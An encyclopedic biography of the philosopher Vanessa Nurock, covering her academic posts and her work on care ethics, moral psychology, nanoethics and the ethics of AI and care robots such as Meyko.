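# Vanessa Nurock: career, books and UNESCO chair

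## Training and academic posts

Vanessa Nurock is a French philosopher who works on moral psychology, care ethics and the ethics of new technologies. She is professor of philosophy at Université Côte d'Azur in Nice, where she also holds a UNESCO chair, a programme of research and teaching on the ethics of the living and the artificial. According to the university's *Overview of the Chair*, the programme aims to involve ethics in the whole process of innovation. Nurock has written an introduction to John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, and a book on whether human beings are moral by nature, as well as work on nanotechnology, genetics and artificial intelligence. She has moved between departments during her career, from philosophy to political science and back.

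Much of Nurock's writing takes up an argument that began in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, gave children hypothetical dilemmas and graded the reasoning behind their answers. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg's scale had six stages, rising from fear of punishment, through other people's approval and the law, to universal principles of justice. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, replied in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built the scale on interviews with boys and that it undervalued another way of thinking about morality. Her example was two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake saw a conflict between property and life, and put life first. Amy would not accept the choice as it stood. She worried about what would happen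 to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and thought that he and the druggist should talk until they found another way. On Kohlberg's scale Amy appeared a full stage less mature than Jake, but Gilligan thought she was answering a different question, about how to maintain the relationships on which people depend. Care ethics, which grew out of this reply, holds that morality starts from relationships, dependence and attention to particular people. The ethics of justice, which Gilligan found built into Kohlberg's scale, holds that morality consists mainly of impartial principles, such as fairness and rights. Gilligan found care reasoning more often in women, but defined it by its theme and not by the speaker's sex.

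Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, took the idea further in 1984 by basing an entire ethics on the relation between a person who cares and the person cared for. French-speaking scholars were considering a similar opposition at about the same time. Digneffe (1985), in *Morale de justice ou morale de responsabilité*, a working paper from the school of criminology at Louvain in Belgium, linked it to the controversy over whether ethical principles are universal. Nurock belongs to a later generation of this debate and does not simply take Gilligan's side. Her 2011 book on moral psychology puts a sense of justice and a sense of care side by side at the core of moral thinking. In a review of the book, *Is It Human Nature to Be Good?*, the philosopher Solange Chavel (2012) asked, among other things, why Nurock had not given the pair a larger role.

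### Education and first publications

Nurock trained in philosophy and in cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, according to *Vanessa Nurock, PhD*, a profile on the website of EPIDAPO, an American laboratory she joined as a visitor in 2016. The profile's heading lists a doctorate, but neither the profile nor the shorter biographies from Nice and Abu Dhabi give the thesis title, date, university or supervisor.

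None of the three biographies mentions a habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate that entitles a scholar to supervise doctoral students. Nurock probably has one, given her present rank, because universities normally require it of full professors. The biographies also do not mention any study in the United States. Her only documented position there is the 2016 research visit, which took place when she already had a university post in Paris and is not evidence of an American degree.

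PhilArchive's index, *Results for 'Nurock Vanessa'*, lists three of her papers from 2007, on very different subjects. One, in the *Revue philosophique de Louvain*, is about moral development and moral education in childhood, a subject on which Kohlberg and Gilligan had disagreed. Another discusses moral and political attraction in the work of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher. The third, written with Alexandre Matzkin for a journal of the history and philosophy of modern physics, is about Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles follow definite paths, and the mismatch between those paths and the ones classical physics would predict. In a 2009 paper in the *Revue philosophique de la France et de l'étranger*, she asked whether there is a moral duty to study morality as a natural object. These papers are what one might expect from someone with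 a double training, but they don't show where she received it or when she finished.

### Montpellier

Nurock's earliest firmly dated affiliation, which later biographies omit, is with the Department of Philosophy at the University of Montpellier III, in the south of France. *Nanoethics* (Nurock 2010), an article in the philosophy-of-chemistry journal *HYLE*, lists this address at the end but not her rank, so her post may have been permanent or temporary. The address shows only where she was when the article appeared.

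Nurock draws on cognitive science in the article. She borrows from the linguist Noam Chomsky the idea that people are born with mental structures that allow them to learn any human language but do not determine which one they will speak. She suggests that the mind may similarly limit the range of moralities human beings can develop without determining which one a person will adopt. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent and Raphaël Larrère, with whom she had edited a collection on nanotechnology two years earlier, along with Bertrand Guillarme and the moral philosopher Ruwen Ogien, for reading drafts, for discussion or for help with the bibliography. She does not identify any of them as a former supervisor.

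### Paris 8

By September 2016 Nurock was an associate professor in political theory and ethics at Université Paris 8 in Saint-Denis, on the northern edge of Paris. She had presumably moved there after the Montpellier article, but the public biographies don't include the year. "Associate professor" is the usual English translation of *maître de conférences*, the lower of the two permanent ranks in a French university, below *professeur des universités*.

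Her post was in the political science department. French academics of both ranks are expected to do research as well as teach, and they normally belong to a laboratory as well as a department. Nurock's laboratory was CRESPPA, the Paris centre for sociological and political research. Université Paris 8's organisation chart (2025) lists it as a "mixed" research unit, meaning one that a university runs jointly with a partner such as the CNRS, the national research agency. She was therefore placed among sociologists and political scientists for both teaching and research, although the university has a separate laboratory for contemporary philosophy. This arrangement is ordinary for the department. Université Paris 8's *Fiche de poste enseignant-chercheur* (2025), which advertises a vacancy for a specialist in elections, also combines a lectureship in political science with research at CRESPPA.

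Nurock also sat on the National Council of Universities (CNU), a body of elected and appointed academics that assesses the qualifications and careers of university staff. The CNU is divided into numbered sections, each covering a discipline or group of disciplines. Nurock served on Section 72, which covers the philosophy and history of science and technology, while the 2025 vacancy falls under Section 04, political science. Academics generally serve on the section they belong to, so the French system probably classed her as a philosopher of science even while she taught political theory. EPIDAPO gives no dates for her term.

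Her research grants from these years are similarly mixed. She led a CNRS project on nanomedicine and was a member of NATCAT, a project funded by the national research funding agency from 2014 to 2017 on environmental change and the categories scholars use to analyse it. From 2016 to 2019 she co-led one strand of "Gender and transmission", a programme of the Paris Lumières group of universities. Her strand was about how children and adults develop and learn gender. She thus returned to the subject of the 2007 paper on moral childhood, now with gender at the centre, as it had been in Gilligan's reply to Kohlberg.

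### Hospital, region and museum

Outside universities, she was a member of the ethics committee of the hospital in Roubaix, near Lille. Such committees advise staff on difficult decisions about patients. She also sat on the council for research, technology and innovation of Centre-Val de Loire, the region around Orléans and Tours. Her EPIDAPO profile lists both memberships but gives no dates or details of her contributions.

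According to Université Côte d'Azur's *The Chair holder*, Nurock was scientific curator of the exhibition "Anatomies de l'étrange" ("Anatomies of the Strange") at the natural history museum in Lille in 2012. This role made her responsible for the exhibition's scholarly content. She also belonged to the museum's expert committee, and by 2016 she was working regularly with several museums, either as a curator or as an organiser of scientific events.

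### The visit to EPIDAPO

On 1 September 2016, Nurock became a visiting associate researcher in philosophy at EPIDAPO, a laboratory in the School of Medicine and Health Sciences at George Washington University in Washington, DC. She kept her post at Paris 8. Neither the end date of the visit nor the amount of time she spent in the United States is public.

The biography that accompanied the visit helps explain why a medical school hosted a political theorist. It describes her work as bioethics in two complementary parts. The first is about the limits that human biology places on moral judgement, and requires knowing what psychologists and neuroscientists have found out about moral thinking. The second is about the moral judgements people make of biology, and covers the more familiar problems of medical ethics as well as the treatment of animals and the environment. Her stated interests at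 the time also included the ethics of robots, so she had begun to work on machines well before the chair in Nice.

### Nice

Nurock moved to Université Côte d'Azur at some point in the next six years. The university's programme for the inaugural sessions of the UNESCO chair, on 29 and 30 September 2022, lists her as a professor, philosopher and member of the Centre de Recherches en Histoire des Idées (CRHI), its centre for research in the history of ideas (Université Côte d'Azur, 2022). This is the earliest firm date for her in Nice.

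Nurock moved from the lower permanent rank in Paris 8's political science department to a full professorship in philosophy in Nice. Université Côte d'Azur now describes her as holder of the chair and deputy director of the CRHI, and gives the environmental problems that new technologies raise as the focus of her current research. It is unclear when she became deputy director. In the 2022 programme, Grégori Jean spoke for the centre in a session for the heads of partner institutions, while Nurock appeared as the chair's scientific coordinator.

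Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi lists Nurock on its website under "Research Centers", but this is not enough to credit her with a post there. The entry, *Dr. Vanessa Nurock*, gives only her two positions in Nice, the professorship and the UNESCO chair, and its short biography covers the same research interests as the one from her own university. The label may reflect some link with a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

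## Books on justice, care and the origins of morality

Between 2008 and 2011, Nurock published an introduction to Rawls, edited a volume on Gilligan and wrote a book on the origins of morality. Rawls had developed the best-known modern ethics of justice, and Gilligan thought this kind of ethics left something out. In the third book, Nurock tried to show how both justice and care could be part of the human mind.

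### From Rawls to Gilligan

Nurock published *Rawls, pour une démocratie juste* ("Rawls, for a just democracy") in 2008. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and accept economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the worst-off also gained. According to Université Côte d'Azur, the judiciary of the city of Buenos Aires published a Spanish translation of the book in 2015.

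Kohlberg drew on Rawls when he described the highest stage of his scale, so Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg also applied indirectly to Rawls. Later care theorists criticized Rawls directly. Brugère (2010), in *Quelle société voulons-nous*, recounts an objection by the American philosopher Eva Kittay, who was thinking of people with severe mental disabilities. Rawls's imagined choosers are rational and independent, and know nothing particular about themselves. Kittay doubted that a theory built on such people could do justice to those who will always depend on others.

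Nurock revised the translation for a new French edition of *In a Different Voice*, published in the same year as the Rawls book. The earlier French translation, available since 1986, was titled *Une si grande différence* ("Such a great difference"), which left out the word "voice". Zaccaï-Reyners (2010) noted in *Les voix de l'éthique* that the new edition gave the voice its full place again by returning to the original title.

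Nurock's edited volume, *Carol Gilligan et l'éthique du care*, followed in 2010, when care had just become a subject of political debate in France. Brugère thought that people often knew little about care and sometimes caricatured it. *Dependencia, género y ética del care* cites Patricia Paperman's chapter on the political reach of care ethics. In her own chapter, Gilligan calls the different voice "a voice of resistance" to existing hierarchies, including the power of men over women. She distinguishes a feminine morality, which leaves care to women, from a feminist ethics, which makes care everyone's concern and gives women's and men's voices equal weight. She also prefers to speak of interdependence because she thinks nobody is ever fully independent.

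Gilligan wanted care to work together with justice, rights and principles, and she argues for this in political terms in her chapter. Nurock treats the relation between care and justice as a question about psychology in her next book.

### Moderate naturalisation

*Sommes-nous naturellement moraux ?* ("Are we naturally moral?") appeared in 2011. Chavel explains in *Le bien est-il bien naturel*, the French original of her review, that the book has two parts. Nurock first works out how moral philosophers should use the sciences, then applies her method to build a model of moral thinking.

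Nurock starts from the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. People often use it as an excuse, as when someone who cannot swim says that they had no duty to dive into the river. Nurock applies it to moral theories. She thinks it would be inhumane to define duty without asking what human beings can do, and then to issue commands that they cannot satisfy. Anyone who writes about duty therefore has a moral reason to study human capacities and how they develop, which requires biology and psychology. Without biology, she writes, ethics is "inhuman" and may even be immoral. Chavel sees this as a moral defence of a principle associated with the American philosopher Owen Flanagan, who held that a moral theory should demand only the kinds of character and conduct possible for creatures like us.

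Nurock thinks the sciences probably tell us less about which moralities are possible than about which are impossible, and she does not expect them to identify the right one. Suppose psychologists showed that no parent could love a stranger's child as much as their own. That would rule out a morality that demanded such love, but many others would remain possible, including some bad ones. Clavien (2012) gives an example in *Nouvelle sociologie et morale naturalisée*, as part of a different debate. She thinks distrust of other ethnic groups is probably a product of evolution, which helps explain why people so often give outsiders less moral weight. A morality that did so would be possible for human beings but still wrong. Nurock therefore describes scientific knowledge as a guard rail for moral theories, necessary but not sufficient. She reasoned similarly in her 2010 article on nanoethics.

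She calls her position moderate naturalisation. She rejects the hope that the empirical sciences will one day absorb moral philosophy, which she thinks misjudges both what the sciences can do and what ethics is for. She also rejects the view that moral philosophers can do their work well while ignoring human psychology.

Chavel first questions the word "can". Nurock accepts that the principle does not apply to each individual, because a man who cannot stop himself from hurting others is still behaving unacceptably. "Can" must therefore refer to what normal human beings are able to do, and Chavel asks who has the authority to say what is normal. She does not think more data would settle this, because the answer also depends on how people use the concept of a human being. The question is awkward for Nurock because her model relies heavily on research into autism and psychopathy, which Chavel's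 review presents as "moral pathologies".

Chavel also asks whether scientific findings can rule out an ethical theory. Her example is virtue ethics, which bases morality on good character traits such as courage and honesty. Some psychologists have found that people's character is much less stable than the theory seems to require. Chavel does not think this refutes virtue ethics, because describing character is different from recommending virtue. A defender of the theory could add that virtue was always supposed to be rare. If Chavel is right, Nurock's test will seldom eliminate a whole theory. More often, it will show that a theory is harder to follow than its defenders had assumed, which is useful to know but does not prove that following it is impossible.

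### Naive morality and moral sense

In the second part of the book, Nurock combines recent research in psychology and cognitive science with the work of Shaftesbury, Hume and Adam Smith, eighteenth-century British philosophers who gave feeling and sympathy a large role in moral judgement. She hypothesises that moral thinking has two main levels, each made up of several modules, or specialised mechanisms.

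She calls the lower level naive morality, by analogy with "naive physics", the expectations people have about objects without being taught, such as that a cup will fall if they let go of it. Naive morality produces quick intuitions. Nurock identifies two "moral cores" within it, a sense of justice and a sense of care, and says there may be others. The upper level, the moral sense, operates after naive morality has produced an evaluation. It allows people to reflect on their intuitions using information from elsewhere in the mind. Suppose a girl sees her father give her brother the larger slice of cake. In Nurock's terms, her immediate feeling that this is unfair comes from naive morality. If she then remembers that her brother missed lunch and changes her mind, she is using her moral sense.

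This arrangement avoids the ranking that Gilligan objected to in Kohlberg, since neither justice nor care is a higher stage than the other. Chavel asks, however, why both are at the lower level. The English translation reads like a complaint that Nurock gives them too little importance, but the French is about their position. It is a good question, because Amy, the eleven-year-old in Gilligan's example, thought the problem through and did not just have a quick feeling for Heinz's wife. Nurock could answer that the sense of care provides only the first impulse, which the moral sense then develops. But then much of what Gilligan meant by care would lie outside the care module.

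Chavel also wonders whether naive morality is morality at all, since it may involve too little thought and intention and amount to instinctive reactions that are hard to call good or bad. Clavien makes a related criticism of two sociologists, Laurence Kaufmann and Laurent Cordonier, who had also used the term "naive morality". She finds it very likely that natural selection favoured naive physics, but says nobody has shown that people with moral intuitions had more descendants. She suggests that morality "surfs" on capacities that evolved for other reasons. Concern for another's welfare, for instance, almost certainly evolved through the care of offspring. Clavien acknowledges opposing evidence, particularly Elliot Turiel's finding that people of different ages and cultures condemn violence and injustice more strongly than bad manners, but replies that other studies contradict it and that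 her own account could also explain it.

Nurock needs to answer Clavien's argument if by a core she means an inherited mechanism that evolved specifically for morality. But she may mean only that people react quickly to unfairness and to need, which fits well with her own account of empathy. In that case, she can accept Clavien's account of where those reactions come from.

### Three kinds of empathy

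Nurock distinguishes three kinds of empathy, and Chavel considers this one of the most stimulating ideas in the book. Agentive empathy is physical. In an example Nurock takes from Smith, a tightrope walker's spectators flinch and sway as if they were on the rope themselves. Emotional empathy is "hot" because we catch another person's feeling, as when we weep with the wounded hero. Situational empathy is "cold" because we grasp another person's circumstances by imagining them, without necessarily sharing the feeling.

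All three contribute to both levels of the model, but a person can have one without the others. Someone may weep with a friend but misunderstand the friend's situation, while someone else understands it perfectly and feels nothing. Nurock can therefore describe several ways in which moral judgement goes wrong, whereas a single notion of empathy would only let her say that a person has more or less of it.

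She describes this in the language of inputs and outputs. The empathic mechanisms produce outputs, naive morality processes them, and its evaluations "activate" the moral sense. Chavel asks whether Nurock means this literally, and whether it makes moral judgement too mechanical. If the language is literal, it implies separate mechanisms that could fail separately, and researchers can look for such failures. As a metaphor, it is a convenient way to sort moral experience, but evidence about autism and psychopathy supports it much less.

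Neither the French nor the English version of the review includes a reply from Nurock. The later books that Université Côte d'Azur lists for her are on other subjects, although she returned to empathy when she argued that machines exploit it.

### Autism and psychopathy

Nurock argues that autism and psychopathy involve different kinds of failure, and that each would call for a different way of compensating. This suggests that morality is not a single faculty, since damage to a single faculty would be expected to weaken all of it. Psychologists commonly draw a similar contrast between cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy, an appropriate emotional response to it. These correspond roughly to Nurock's cold and hot kinds of empathy. Autistic people tend to have more difficulty with cognitive empathy, and people with psychopathic traits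 with affective empathy.

Later research supports this picture fairly well for autism. In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) gave a questionnaire about moral values to 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults. The two groups scored the same on care, meaning concern for the vulnerable and dislike of harm. In a smaller subgroup who also answered questions about empathy, the autistic participants scored lower on cognitive empathy but about the same on affective empathy. Their concern for others correlated with affective empathy (0.29) but not significantly with cognitive empathy. The answers were self-reported, and people do not always act on the values they endorse. Still, the results suggest that affective ("hot") and cognitive ("cold") empathy are separable, and that a person can care about others without being good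 at reading them.

They also make it harder to call autism a moral pathology, since the autistic participants did not differ substantially from the others on any of the questionnaire's five values. The differences researchers do find often concern other people's intentions. According to *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism*, autistic people who judge an accident, such as one child knocking another over while running, tend to give more weight to the outcome and less to the child's intention. The same review notes that young autistic people can often identify others' mental states as well as their peers if they have more time. This fits Nurock's idea of compensation, and might suggest that the difference lies in how people use information about minds, which is closer to her upper level than to her lower one.

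Greenberg and colleagues found less support for treating justice and care as separate cores. Among autistic participants, fairness scores rose with the drive to analyse things as systems of rules, which might suggest that a sense of justice need not depend on empathy. But among non-autistic people in a second sample, affective empathy predicted both care and fairness.

The evidence on psychopathy is more mixed. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* reports that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were no worse at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. This is consistent with cold empathy surviving in psychopathy, but naming an emotion in a photograph is a narrower skill than imagining someone's circumstances.

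It is less clear whether psychopathy changes moral judgement itself. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas (0.16) and with less developed moral reasoning on tests derived from Kohlberg's scale (0.10). Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. In one earlier study the paper discusses, psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did, and the researchers concluded that such offenders know right from wrong but do not care.

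Part of the weakness may come from the dilemmas. Someone who would push a man off a bridge to stop a train and save five people may care a lot about the five, or very little about the rule against killing, and a simple score would be the same either way. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that measures these attitudes separately. It reports a robust link between psychopathic traits and weaker sensitivity to moral norms, though mainly among online workers and students.

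Philosophers also disagree about what a normal-looking answer from a psychopath would prove. According to *Introduction to the emotional grammar of psychopaths* (2026), some regard such judgements as superficial imitations that count only as moral talk, because the emotions that would give them force are missing. Chavel raises a similar question about naive morality, in which quick feeling is present but reflection seems to be missing. None of these researchers aimed to test Nurock's model, and their results support her division of empathy better than her division between two levels of moral thought. To show that the levels are distinct, someone would have to find people whose quick moral intuitions are intact but who cannot revise them, or the reverse.

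### Animals

If human morality grows out of capacities such as emotional contagion, as Nurock's naturalism suggests, some animals may share part of its basis. Clavien thinks looking for morality in animals is relatively uninteresting, and would rather study how each of the underlying capacities evolved in apes and other social species. Nurock's own work on animals, as far as her biographies describe it, is mainly about how humans should treat them. EPIDAPO lists animal ethics among her research interests.

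Her main book-length contribution is *Le Multinaturalisme* (2013), a collective volume that she edited with Florence Burgat. *Liste complete publications* (Burgat, 2023) lists it as a 280-page collection in honour of Catherine Larrère, a philosopher known for her work on the environment. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro had already made the title term familiar. He used it for a view he found among Amazonian peoples, that humans and animals share one kind of culture but inhabit different natures.

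Burgat had written and edited much more on animals than Nurock had. In 2001 she edited a book on whether farm animals have a right to welfare, and in 2010 a large collection on animal behaviour, presented in its subtitle as a critique of reductionism. Nurock was arguing against reductionism in moral philosophy at about the same time.

Care ethics has led to different views on how to treat animals. In *Carnivorisme éthique*, Pignataro (2019) describes how the American feminists Josephine Donovan and Carol Adams used it to argue for vegetarianism and an end to the exploitation of animals. In France, where academic interest in care grew from the 2000s, it led to different conclusions, and Pignataro asks whether care ethics is compatible with livestock farming. Nurock's biographies do not include her position on this question.

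## From nanotechnology to artificial intelligence

Nurock's first work on the ethics of technology concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Her 2008 collection with Bensaude-Vincent and Larrère, *Bionano-éthique*, dealt with its uses in biology. She then led the ethics strand of Nano2E, a project on the epistemology and ethics of nanotechnology that the French national research agency funded from 2009 to 2012. According to EPIDAPO, her CNRS project NANOCARE (2014–2017) studied nanomedicine through care ethics.

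At that time, people disagreed about what "nanoethics" was. Goffi (2022) calls Bensaude-Vincent and Nurock's overview of the disagreement excellent. Some people used ethics as a set of recipes for getting the public to accept the technology. Specialists in ethics treated nanoethics as one more branch of applied ethics, and institutions treated it as rules of good governance. Goffi adds that neither the specialists nor the institutions identified what was distinctive about the problems.

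### Ethics for, from and with nanotechnology

In her 2010 article, Nurock asks whether nanotechnology raises any moral problem of its own. She begins by distinguishing two meanings of "the ethics of nanotechnologies". An ethics *for* nanotechnologies starts from moral principles to which the technology should adjust, while an ethics *from* nanotechnologies starts from what the technology changes, to which ethics should adapt.

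Nurock tests the first idea on three moral theories, as people use them in public debate. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, appeal to virtue ethics because it is about becoming better. Nurock replies that virtue requires moderation, effort and a community, and that almost instant enhancement is more like doping. Official reports tend to focus on consequences, but the consequences of nanotechnology are hard to predict, and she thinks ethics is more than a calculation of costs and benefits. Opponents appeal to duties not to interfere with nature, divine creation or human dignity. She answers that human beings have always interfered with nature, that a secular society would not object on behalf of a divine order, and that "dignity" is too vague to support a ban. She suspects that in each case people chose the theory that suited a view they already held.

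Nurock says in a footnote that her arguments are about how people use the theories, not whether the theories could in principle give a satisfactory account. A consequentialist could agree that forecasts about nanotechnology are poor and still think that we should judge it by its expected harms and benefits.

The case for an ethics *from* nanotechnologies depends on NBIC, the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. A 2002 American report celebrated it in verse: "If the Cognitive Scientists can think it, the Nano people can build it." The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy saw this as a programme to mechanise the mind. Nurock thinks he overlooks the side of cognitive science that comes from Chomsky, which had led her to suggest that the mind limits the range of human moralities. She argues that if brain implants or genetic engineering changed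 the structure of the mind, they would change that range too, possibly without anyone intending it. People would then have to judge the change with the capacities it had altered.

Nurock admits that accidental effects of this kind were unrealistic at the time, and she distinguishes them from a more concrete problem. Doctors can use implants to stimulate the muscles of a patient with a damaged spinal cord, and the same technique could move the patient's hand against their will. This would leave the patient's moral capacities intact but make it harder to decide who was responsible for the movement.

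Early in the article, Nurock favours an ethics *from* nanotechnologies over an ethics *for* them. By the end she thinks both are necessary, and she calls the combination an ethics *with* nanotechnologies. She compares it to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. She says the methods for putting an ethics *with* nanotechnologies into practice have still to be invented.

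### Building ethics into machines

By 2019 Nurock was asking similar questions about artificial intelligence. She edited an issue of the French journal *Cités* on AI (no. 80) and contributed an article on whether AI has a gender. She then wrote "What Does 'Ethical by Design' Mean?" with the roboticist Raja Chatila and the philosopher Marie-Hélène Parizeau. It is a chapter in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (Braunschweig and Ghallab, 2021), which grew out of a forum held in Paris in October 2019.

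President Emmanuel Macron had used the English phrase "ethics by design" in a 2018 speech on AI, and the three authors worried that it would become a buzzword. Engineers and toxicologists already spoke of "safety by design" when they tried to reduce the risks of new materials from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, had earlier developed "privacy by design", in which designers build the protection of personal data into a system.

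Nurock, Chatila and Parizeau accept the idea behind all three phrases, that designers should think about harm before it happens. They also think a code of ethics for programmers would be a step forward, especially if students also took an ethics course. But they do not think privacy by design can rely mainly on individual consent, because a single user has little power against a large company or a state. They also object to reducing ethics to a list of principles that someone writes in advance and others apply.

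Their sharpest criticism is of "moral machines". Suppose a driverless car cannot avoid a collision. Its software labels each thing the sensors detect, for example as a cyclist or a pedestrian, with some uncertainty. It then chooses the option that ranks best by values programmers have set. The three authors regard this as a computation very far from human moral judgement. Programmers could instead train the software on people's answers to dilemmas, such as those Edmond Awad and colleagues collected in the Moral Machine experiment. The three authors reply that these answers reflect what people are willing to accept, which may differ from what is right. People may also behave differently on a real road than when they click a button.

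Nurock had made a further objection in *¿Puede prestar cuidados la Inteligencia Artificial?* (Nurock, 2020), a paper whose English title is "Can AI care?". Kohlberg used dilemmas because they had no correct answer, which let him concentrate on people's reasons. Engineers who use dilemmas to find the correct answer have therefore misunderstood their purpose. These engineers also exclude people like Amy, who looked for a way out of the Heinz dilemma. A car does have to do something in the last second before a crash, when there is no time for Amy's kind of conversation. But designers and governments have years to discuss speed limits, road layouts and where driverless cars should go, and Amy's approach is more useful in those discussions.

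The three authors treat "fairness by design" similarly. They support efforts to find and remove bias, but do not think fairness is the whole of ethics. In an example from Nurock's 2020 paper, some voice-recognition systems in cars worked properly for men but not for women, and an executive at one supplier suggested training women to speak louder. Adding more women's voices to the data might have fixed the fault, but Nurock also asks why the designers treated a man's voice as the standard and why anyone thought women should adapt to the machine.

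The authors' own proposal responds to a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, but by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change. The authors therefore want ethics to be part of every stage, including planning, construction and use. Following the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, they treat the release of a new technology as an experiment on society with no control group, and ask when such an experiment is morally acceptable.

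They suggest four questions, adapted from the American care theorist Joan Tronto. What do we care about in developing AI? Whom do we care for, and have we attended to the most vulnerable? Have we taken users' choices and needs into account? Can we govern AI together and democratically? They call the result an ethics *with* AI and credit the phrase to Nurock's article on nanotechnology.

These are good questions for a design team to ask, but they do not settle what to do when the answers conflict. For instance, an isolated old man might want a talking robot that his daughter thinks is bad for him, and attention to the vulnerable could support either of them. The authors say they are not offering a procedure that engineers could code. Their proposal is therefore better for ensuring that someone raises a problem than for deciding when a project should stop.

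### The French and English books

In 2024 Nurock brought her work on several technologies together in *Quelle éthique pour les nouvelles technologies ?* (Nurock, 2024) ("What ethics for the new technologies?"), published by Vrin. About 40 pages cover nanotechnology, and the next 70 or so cover "cybergenetics", where genetics and computing overlap. This part includes "recreational" genetics, the DNA tests that companies sell directly to consumers. Most of the rest is about AI, with sections on "autonomous" machines and on "relational" AI.

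The Belgian publisher Peeters then brought out *Care in an Era of New Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Nurock, 2025). The two books overlap a good deal. In both, Nurock treats the new technologies as a system, compares the present upheaval with the Enlightenment, and discusses relational responsibility and what she calls the artificialist fallacy. She also looks for a middle way in both. In the summary of the French book, she rejects both blind adoration and panic, and in the summary of the English one, she rejects both stubborn resistance and the belief that well-managed technology will solve everything.

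The English book's title and subtitle refer to care and relationships, while the French subtitle lists the three technologies. Université Côte d'Azur does not describe the English book as a translation. It is probably a reworking of the same material for readers interested in care ethics, though how much text the two books share is uncertain.

### Connexion, relation and responsibility

Richard Brons, a Dutch scholar of philosophy and literature, reviewed the English book in *A.I. doesn't care*, published by Ethics of Care. He sees the contrast between connexion and relation as the core of Nurock's analysis. A connexion is a technical link that people can count and standardise, while a relation is reciprocal and involves empathy and responsibility. A phone can record that a man sent his grandmother three messages this week, but their relation also depends on whether he knows that she is afraid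 of Thursday's hospital appointment and whether she can rely on him to come. By Brons's account, Nurock thinks NBIC technologies multiply connexions while weakening relations. She also draws on Gilligan's later work to argue that this loss helps patriarchy persist.

Messages can sustain a relationship, particularly between people who live far apart. The contrast between relationships and mere connexions is therefore more useful for asking what people do with a technology than for sorting technologies into good and bad. Nurock seems to use it this way when, in Brons's summary, she asks which of the two a technology encourages.

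The artificialist fallacy takes its name from the naturalistic fallacy, which in its popular sense is the mistake of thinking that whatever is natural must be good. Brons describes Nurock's version as the belief that whatever is technically possible is good or inevitable. Her 2020 paper gives a slightly different version, which starts from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's argument that people come to see relations of domination, especially between men and women, as natural. Nurock thinks that writing such relations into software goes a step further, because people assume that a machine is impartial and that its results must therefore be morally good.

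The two versions call for different answers. If a bank's software turns down more women than men for loans, a manager who thinks the result must be fair because a computer produced it is making the mistake described in 2020. An audit might correct that mistake. A manager who admits the software is unfair but says every bank will use it anyway is making the mistake Brons describes. An audit would not help this manager, who needs to see that banks and governments still have a choice.

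This is partly why Nurock adds imagination to ethics and politics. Her term "polethics", based on the work of the French poet Michel Deguy, combines ethics, politics and poetics. Brons presents it as more of an outlook than a method. Poetics matters because the stories people tell about technology can help to bring about the future they describe. If a health minister is convinced that robots will soon look after the elderly, the ministry may train fewer carers, and the robots may then become necessary.

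Nurock also worries that responsibility disappears in complicated systems, since a company can blame its software, the programmers can blame the data, and so on. Her answer is relational responsibility, which draws on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Young wrote that there had been too much blame and not enough responsibility. Responsibility in Young's sense is forward-looking, unlike blame, and people can share it even if none of them caused the harm. In Nurock's version, it means cultivating the relations that prevent harm and sustain democracy. A company might welcome this language precisely because it avoids blame, but someone harmed by a faulty product still needs to know who was at fault. Relational responsibility is therefore more convincing as an addition to blame than as a replacement for it.

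### Meyko

Nurock's main example of artificial care is Meyko, a small French robot for children with chronic illnesses. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Meyko le compagnon des enfants asthmatiques* describes how eight-year-old Éloïse uses hers. When her treatment is due, Meyko's face turns sad. She asks her parents for her inhaler and holds it near the robot, which detects a tag on it. Once she has taken the medicine, she hugs Meyko to confirm the dose, and its smile returns. Her parents can follow the treatment on an app and share the record with her doctor.

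Nurock argues in her 2020 paper that this arrangement confuses two meanings of care. Taking care of someone includes practical tasks such as reminding a child to use an inhaler, and machines can do some of them. Caring about someone means being concerned for them, which she thinks nobody can automate. Parents usually take care of their children because they care about them. A child who takes medicine to please Meyko may infer that the robot cares too, but Meyko has no concern for the child, who only imagines it.

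According to Brons, Nurock adds in the English book that the machine does not even pretend to care. People who act "as if" something were true know at some level that they are pretending, whereas a machine only executes its program. She criticises designers for exploiting people's readiness to see feeling in a face or a voice, which also helps them form moral communities.

Nurock is more moderate about existing devices. In 2020 she acknowledged that parents of sick children need relief, and said that designers meant such robots only to reinforce parental care, although Meyko was close to the limit. She was seriously worried about robots that replaced parents' concern or arrived very early in a child's life. She compared Meyko with Robin, a British robot programmed to behave like a toddler with diabetes, which lets children practise what they know about their own illness.

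The conceptual part of her argument seems right about Meyko. A reminder is not concern, even if it works well and comes with a sad face. Proving that no machine could ever care about anyone would require a further argument about what minds need. There is still concern in the situation, since Éloïse's parents use the robot because they care about her.

### The defence of care robots

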